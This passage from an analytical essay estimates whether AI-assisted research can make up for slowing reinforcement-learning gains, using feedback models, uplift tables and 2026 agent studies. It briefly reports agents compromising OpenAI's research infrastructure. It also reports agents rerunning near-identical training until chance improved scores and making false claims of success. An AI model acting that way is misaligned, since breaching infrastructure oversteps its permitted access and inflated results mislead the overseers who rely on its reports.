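Later evidence goes somewhat against the earlier essay, which predicted that AI would bring no obvious acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that an acceleration had begun by late 2026, although the estimate is uncertain. The essay also suggested watching whether laboratories shift compute from research to serving customers, since a company that expected its research to compound would put research first. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic still used most of its compute for research and development.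 This shows what the company expected, which is weaker evidence than a measured return on research.

### A higher pace or a compounding one

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still permanently speed up progress, as long as the laboratory keeps adding people and machines. If the feedback strength k stays constant, progress settles at 1/(1 − k) times its normal rate. For example, when k is one half, better AI supplies half of the growth in research effort needed as new ideas get harder to find, so the same growth in people and machines supports progress at twice the normal rate.

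The table starts when AI begins to help, with the pace still normal. As in the fading example, other research effort grows 2.2-fold a year and λ is 1.

| Feedback strength | Pace after 1 year | After 2 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.8 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.5 | 7.9 | no limit |

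A modest speedup lasts in the second and third rows because AI keeps improving, whereas in the fading example AI helped once and then stopped improving.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong the feedback has been by multiplying the effects of better methods on capability, of capability on research effort, and of research effort on methods. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. On a logarithmic scale, that is a feedback strength of roughly 0.6, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They caution that the calculation is rough and that the gain per point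 has recently been rising.

The feedback strength could also be lower, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The index rose about 14 points a year, or about 25 points between early 2025 and late 2026. If researcher uplift reached 2x to 3x in that period, the gain was only about 3 to 4.5 percent per index point. That corresponds to a feedback strength of 0.2 to 0.3 and a long-run pace of 1.25 to 1.5 times normal. Counting experiment compute separately from labor would reduce the feedback strength further.

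Feedback can also exceed one for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect it when AI improves some parts of model development much more than others. By Amdahl's law, if AI improves only a step that takes half of the training compute, it can at most halve the total. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already gets 50 percent of a chip's possible performance can at most double its speed. AI probably brings the largest gains where results are quick to check, so a few quarters of rapid acceleration could come from using up those gains.

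You can't tell much about the long run from the early pace. After one year, progress would be 1.5 times as fast as normal with a feedback strength of 0.6 and 2.2 times as fast with a strength of 1.0. Both figures fall within the range of about 1.3 to 3 that would not have surprised METR for Anthropic. The difference would be clearer if the laboratory stopped adding people and machines once progress was twice as fast as normal. With a feedback strength of 0.6, the pace would drop to about 1.2 times normal within a year. At exactly 1.0 it would stay at twice normal, and above 1.0 it would keep rising.

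## Could modest speedups make up for the lost gains?

A researcher uplift of 2 to 3, the likely range at a leading laboratory in late 2026, would replace only part of the progress lost when gains from reinforcement learning slow. The amount it replaces depends mainly on how much of overall progress comes from software, because uplift speeds up only that portion. The example below uses round numbers to illustrate this and is not a forecast.

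Training compute grows fourfold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate. Software efficiency triples every year without AI's help, software progress varies with labor to the power 0.55, as in Greenblatt's rule, and experiment compute stays on its old trend. Effective compute then doubles about 3.6 times a year, with 2 doublings from training compute and 1.6 from software. A researcher uplift of U speeds up only the software part, so

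overall speedup = (2 + 1.6 · U^0.55) / 3.6

The size of the loss is also an assumption. Anthropic estimates that METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. Suppose slower reinforcement learning gains return the doubling time to seven months, and the time horizon grows in step with effective compute.

| Researcher uplift | Speedup in software progress | Speedup in overall progress | Doubling time of the time horizon |
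|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 months |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 5.8 months |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 5.1 months |
| 6 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 months |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 months |

An uplift of 2 recovers about a quarter of the lost pace, and an uplift of 3 recovers about half. Recovering all of it takes roughly a sixfold uplift, because overall progress has to be 1.75 times as fast and software has to supply the whole increase. Software efficiency would then improve about 19-fold a year instead of threefold.

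The essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in labor productivity makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, slightly more than the 1.13 times in this example. The two estimates would agree if software supplied two thirds of progress instead of the 44 percent assumed here.

The table measures uplift against a baseline without AI. That baseline fits the seven-month trend, most of which dates from before AI helped much with research. But some of the four-month pace may already come from AI's help. If so, flattening wouldn't push the doubling time all the way back to seven months, because AI would still be helping.

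A sixfold uplift would also be enough only at the start, because the effect of a one-time speedup fades. If research effort normally grows 2.2-fold a year, as in the earlier example, keeping up the four-month pace would require an uplift of about 20-fold after six months and about 70-fold after a year.

### Other growth rates

The estimates Tadepalli collected of how fast software improves range from less than 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The higher rates in the next table are there only to show how the result changes. Each row starts from a seven-month doubling time and shows what it would take to return to four months. The last column assumes that the growth of training compute also slows to a doubling each year.

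| Yearly growth of software efficiency | Overall speedup from an uplift of 3 | Uplift needed if training compute grows 4-fold | Uplift needed if it grows 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.2 | 14 | 26 |
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 8.5 | 14 |
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.5 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

In every row, the required uplift is outside the likely range for late 2026. Even if all progress came from software rather than training compute, the required uplift would be 2.8, near the top of that range. So the software growth rate affects the size of the shortfall but has little effect on the conclusion that today's uplift falls short.

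If training compute grew more slowly while software efficiency tripled each year, an uplift of about 2.4 would only keep the doubling time at seven months, leaving nothing to make up for the lost gains from reinforcement learning. Growth in experiment compute would probably slow as well. If it also doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the laboratory would have half the experiment compute it expected after a year, and by Greenblatt's rule its researchers would have to be another 1.8 times as productive to compensate.

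These calculations treat AI's help as a general increase in labor. A laboratory could do better by aiming that help at whatever limits its progress, which it might do in four main ways.

### Making reinforcement learning cheaper

Once reinforcement learning takes up most of a training run, the yearly gain from adding compute to it could fall to a fifth of its old size, as calculated earlier. Needing less compute for a given result has the same effect as adding compute, so if better methods cut that requirement tenfold in a year, the yearly gain would return to about half its old size. Restoring all of it would take a 250-fold cut every year, which is hard to imagine continuing for long.

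Much of the cost may lie outside the main training run. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that laboratories might need to run many experiments in parallel to learn which problems, graders and techniques work, and that if this overhead persists, it could limit how far reasoning models scale. AI agents can do much of this work, and laboratory staff were already using AI tools to build training environments that year.

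There is now good evidence that agents can design training recipes when the goal is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to train one of ten faults out of an existing model. The faults included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and checked the result against public benchmarks.

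The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had benchmarks, and removing a known fault while largely preserving a model's abilities is a different task from giving it new abilities.

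*Athanor*, a system from October 2026, sets a task closer to what a laboratory needs. An agent must take a model fresh from pretraining and improve six capabilities at once, with no stronger model to copy from. The agent writes its own data and training programs and decides what to run. The final test uses questions the agent never sees, which matters because a recipe tuned to visible scores can look much better than it is.

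Graders are the harder problem, because most of the work still left to people lacks a quick automatic check, so reinforcement learning can't train models on it directly. In an April 2026 experiment that Anthropic describes, Claude-powered agents tried to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, at a compute cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour.

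If such methods worked on leading models, a laboratory could use reinforcement learning in areas where it currently can't grade answers well. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

Security can raise the cost of reinforcement learning. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training and brought it back with heavy restrictions. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. As the agents in training become more capable, a laboratory may have to spend more on containing them, which would use up some of the savings from cheaper recipes.

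This still looks like the most promising of the four routes in the short run. Its goals are measurable, the experiments can be small, and agents have beaten people at something similar. Its weakness is that recipes found on small models may not work in training runs thousands of times larger.

### Finding a different method

Reinforcement learning on reasoning models became a new source of gains when pretraining had been the main one, and another method might replace it in turn. The 2026 evidence shows agents finding many small improvements to existing training code, but much less of the kind of invention that creates a new source of gains.

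The best-known case is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let a coding agent experiment on the training of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. Together, these changes made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster. If software efficiency triples every year, that gain equals about five weeks of ordinary progress, which would be remarkable for two days of unattended work. But Karpathy's code was small and less heavily optimized than a leading laboratory's.

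Later work on the same kind of code shows how quickly such gains can shrink. *AutoScientists* (2026) compared a team of cooperating agents with a single autoresearch agent. It scored models in bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Both started at 0.998. The team reached about 0.978 in 34 experiments, and the single agent needed 65.

The single agent and the team then both restarted from the best program the team had found in its first 50 experiments, which scored 0.9777. The single agent found no further improvements in 100 experiments, while the team found seven in 93 and improved the score to 0.9730. The team's first 50 experiments had gained about four times as much as the next 93. Its returns fell steeply, although organizing the agents better did postpone the point where they stopped finding improvements.

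*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) gives some reason to expect the supply to last longer. It set agents nine efficiency goals in language modeling, and ideas found for one goal could serve as starting points for another. A program that combined selected ideas also produced a better model. Laboratories have many such goals, so agents could keep finding improvements for a long time even if each search eventually stops yielding them. That would keep software progress going, but it wouldn't replace reinforcement learning.

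#### The budget at which people win

None of these projects compares agents with people on code that people have already worked hard to improve. METR (2026) argued in April that public contests are useful for this comparison because they record human progress over time. It chose the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

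In July 2026, METR used the contest to estimate what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind the other entries. It concluded that each 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, costing roughly $2,500.

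METR then ran six models as unassisted agents, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days, and re-tested every claimed improvement. The improvements claimed by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement that held up | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of the speedup worth keeping, by the contest maintainer's estimate | about 60% | about 50% |
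| Expenditure horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| If they need $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| If they need $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's central estimate is that $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4 percent. People cut the contest's training time by 57 percent between January 2025 and April 2026. At that rate, a gain of 1.5 percent takes about a week.

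The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most of their runs, partly because METR gave them continuous access to 32 chips, while the human figure leaves out compute. The starting code also contained some improvements made by AI. But the largest speedup the agents reached matters more than their cost, and METR found that making them cheaper would probably not raise it. METR's explanation is that if agents can reach only certain kinds of improvement, they do well until those run out, and a second run doesn't double the gain.

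The agents also made different kinds of improvements than people had. The contest's maintainer liked a few of the agents' ideas, such as GPT-5.5's rewrite of the program that loads the training data, but called their changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help less with other models. People working on the contest had invented the Muon optimizer, a new way of adjusting a model's internal numbers that AI developers widely adopted.

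One finding in the study supports the view that speedups will last. As people cut the training time from three minutes to a minute and a half, each 1 percent improvement took about the same amount of labor. If AI research in general worked this way, improvements wouldn't get harder to find as research progressed, and a sixfold uplift would be enough for much longer than the fading calculation implies. METR calls this conclusion very weak and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

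The study also tests agents working alone. In most laboratories, people use agents for tuning and do the inventive work themselves, which could get better results than either people or agents alone.

#### Inventing a training technique

Owen and Bye's test is closer to the search for a successor to reinforcement learning, because agents tried to match a training technique that people had invented. They gave 3,000 chip-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. A generous assessment credited Sol with 35 percent of the human technique's gain. That fell to 15 percent after Owen and Bye excluded improvements outside the task's scope and allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved nothing. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score.

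Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still failed to match it, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too. Someone has to check every claim, so false claims of success take up the time of people who are in short supply.

Anthropic responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are good at that work. Anthropic's account fairly describes how an existing method improves. But if the main method stops producing gains, the laboratory needs one of the rare ideas, and Anthropic itself says that getting past a stalled trend might take a new architecture. Cheap agents would let the laboratory try more candidate ideas, which should improve its chances somewhat,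 though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Earning revenue that buys compute

AI can fund more research even if it doesn't speed research up. Customers pay for partly automated tools, and AI companies spend that money on chips for training and experiments.

AI companies' revenue grew very fast in 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks these figures, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. At that rate, it would grow roughly sevenfold in a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

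Anthropic planned to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026). It had spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its spending kept growing fourfold a year, $567 billion would last a little over two years.

That enormous sum only pays for the existing trend. To restore the four-month pace through compute alone, with software efficiency tripling each year, training compute would have to grow about 26-fold a year. With an uplift of 3, it would still have to grow about tenfold. Chip factories can't expand that fast, and a company can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips indefinitely. Revenue is therefore more likely to prevent a second slowdown, in training compute, than to make up for the first one. Preventing the second would still help a lot, since the earlier table shows that it would raise the uplift needed from about 6 to about 9.

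The plan could also fail because customers may leave just as gains slow. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's cloud commitments are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. If gains flatten, cheaper competitors have time to catch up, and customers have less reason to pay for the best model. The Financial Times story that Willison cites already reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well.

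Anthropic argues that companies are still early in adopting existing AI, and that even models frozen at their mid-2026 level would bring major changes. If so, revenue could keep growing for some time after capability slowed. I would be more confident of that growth over a year or two than over five, because competition lowers the price of any fixed level of capability.

### Lasting until AI can take over more tasks

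The remaining route only requires progress to continue until AI can do tasks that people do now, even if the speedup doesn't match the lost gains. Uplift then rises, and the table's lower rows apply.

Toner and colleagues write that high degrees of automation will probably require AI to complete tasks that take people several months. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That horizon would have to double about five more times to reach three months of work, or about 500 hours.

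| Course of progress from April 2026 | Doubling time | Time horizon reaches 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No flattening | 4 months | December 2027 |
| Flattening, uplift of 3 | 5.1 months | May 2028 |
| Flattening, uplift of 2 | 5.8 months | September 2028 |
| Flattening, no help from AI | 7 months | March 2029 |

Modest speedups cut the delay from 15 months to between five and nine. These dates are for a 50 percent success rate on well-specified tasks. Reliable automation would need more than that, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the dates.

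The laboratories' own timelines fall within the same period. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. In the illustration, if gains flatten and the uplift is 2 to 3, OpenAI would miss its date, but Clark's might still be met.

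Several measures from 2026 suggest that AI was taking over tasks quickly. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports daily bills of up to $23,000. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for a junior researcher, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, so the heaviest users' agents cost far more than the users' own labor. A company wouldn't spend that much unless it thought the agents were useful. More agent labor also takes more compute, leaving less for experiments.

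At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May. Another copy of Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded. Anthropic's index of Claude-led research also rose quickly in 2026.

The evidence on judgment is weaker than it first appears. Claude's choice of the next research step beat the human researcher's 64 percent of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Models with this record are useful advisers, but they aren't ready to replace the person choosing the direction.

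This route also depends on which abilities are improving more slowly. Laboratories have used reinforcement learning to teach models to carry out long tasks, so a slowdown in its gains could delay automation of the remaining human tasks more than it slows average progress. The illustration assumes that every ability slows equally, which is probably too optimistic.

### Will the speedup shrink before automation arrives?

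Some observers expect today's speedup from AI to shrink when compute growth slows. Rapid compute growth lets researchers run experiments every year that were too expensive the year before. The first results from a new kind of experiment are usually easy to get, and AI helps researchers get them quickly. When compute grows slowly, there are fewer easy results, and the speed of the remaining research still depends mainly on people.

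OpenAI's figures are compatible with this view. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly, and it expects compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become more important limits. The decline in *AutoScientists* from the first 50 experiments to the next 93 follows a similar pattern on a tiny scale.

Toner and colleagues observe that current AI systems can use what was in their training data or what someone gives them for a particular task, but can't accumulate skills as people do. A model's skill at a new kind of problem mostly improves only when a new version is released. If each version brings a smaller improvement, AI's help with unfamiliar research will also improve more slowly. Better tools for storing notes and passing on results may solve part of this problem.

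Those who expect automation to arrive first reply that nothing makes the remaining tasks especially hard to automate. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. It adds that even if Claude never acquires good taste, people who spend their time setting directions will each steer far more work than before, so progress would still compound. The claim about taste is plausible but untested. The claim about compounding is too strong on the evidence here, because more work per person raises the level of output, but whether the gain keeps growing depends on the returns to research.

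The CSET workshop of July 2025 brought both groups together, and Toner and colleagues recorded four scenarios. In two of them, automation keeps spreading and progress either compounds (the explosion) or runs out (the fizzle). In a third, based on Amdahl's law, AI automates areas such as coding and running experiments but not the creation of new research programs, so progress stays manageable and people remain closely involved. In the fourth, the expanding pie, progress may be very fast, but people stay central because it keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make.

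Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off while AI is still less capable than people in some important areas. They agreed that an explosion was possible and that this justified preparing now, but disagreed about how likely it was.

The workshop also found that new evidence might not settle the matter, because each side can explain away results that seem to count against it. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people expecting slow progress could conclude that the models lacked general intelligence, while people expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI takes over more tasks, those expecting fast progress predict that this will speed up the automation of the rest, and those expecting slow progress reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

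METR's expenditure study can be read in the same two ways. The horizon rose from zero for GPT-5 to $2,300 for GPT-5.5, which could be the start of sustained rapid growth. But the newer agents still mostly tuned settings, so the rapid progress may be approaching a limit.

If reinforcement learning gains flattened, the disagreement would be easier to test, because the two sides would expect different things from the same laboratory. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of hard-to-automate work, and how companies divide experiment compute between designs by people and designs by AI. If AI's share of the designs kept rising for a year after the gains flattened, and the results held up in large training runs, it would be hard to maintain that automation had depended on reinforcement learning's early pace. A stall in that share within a few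 months would be the best evidence so far that the speedup will shrink.
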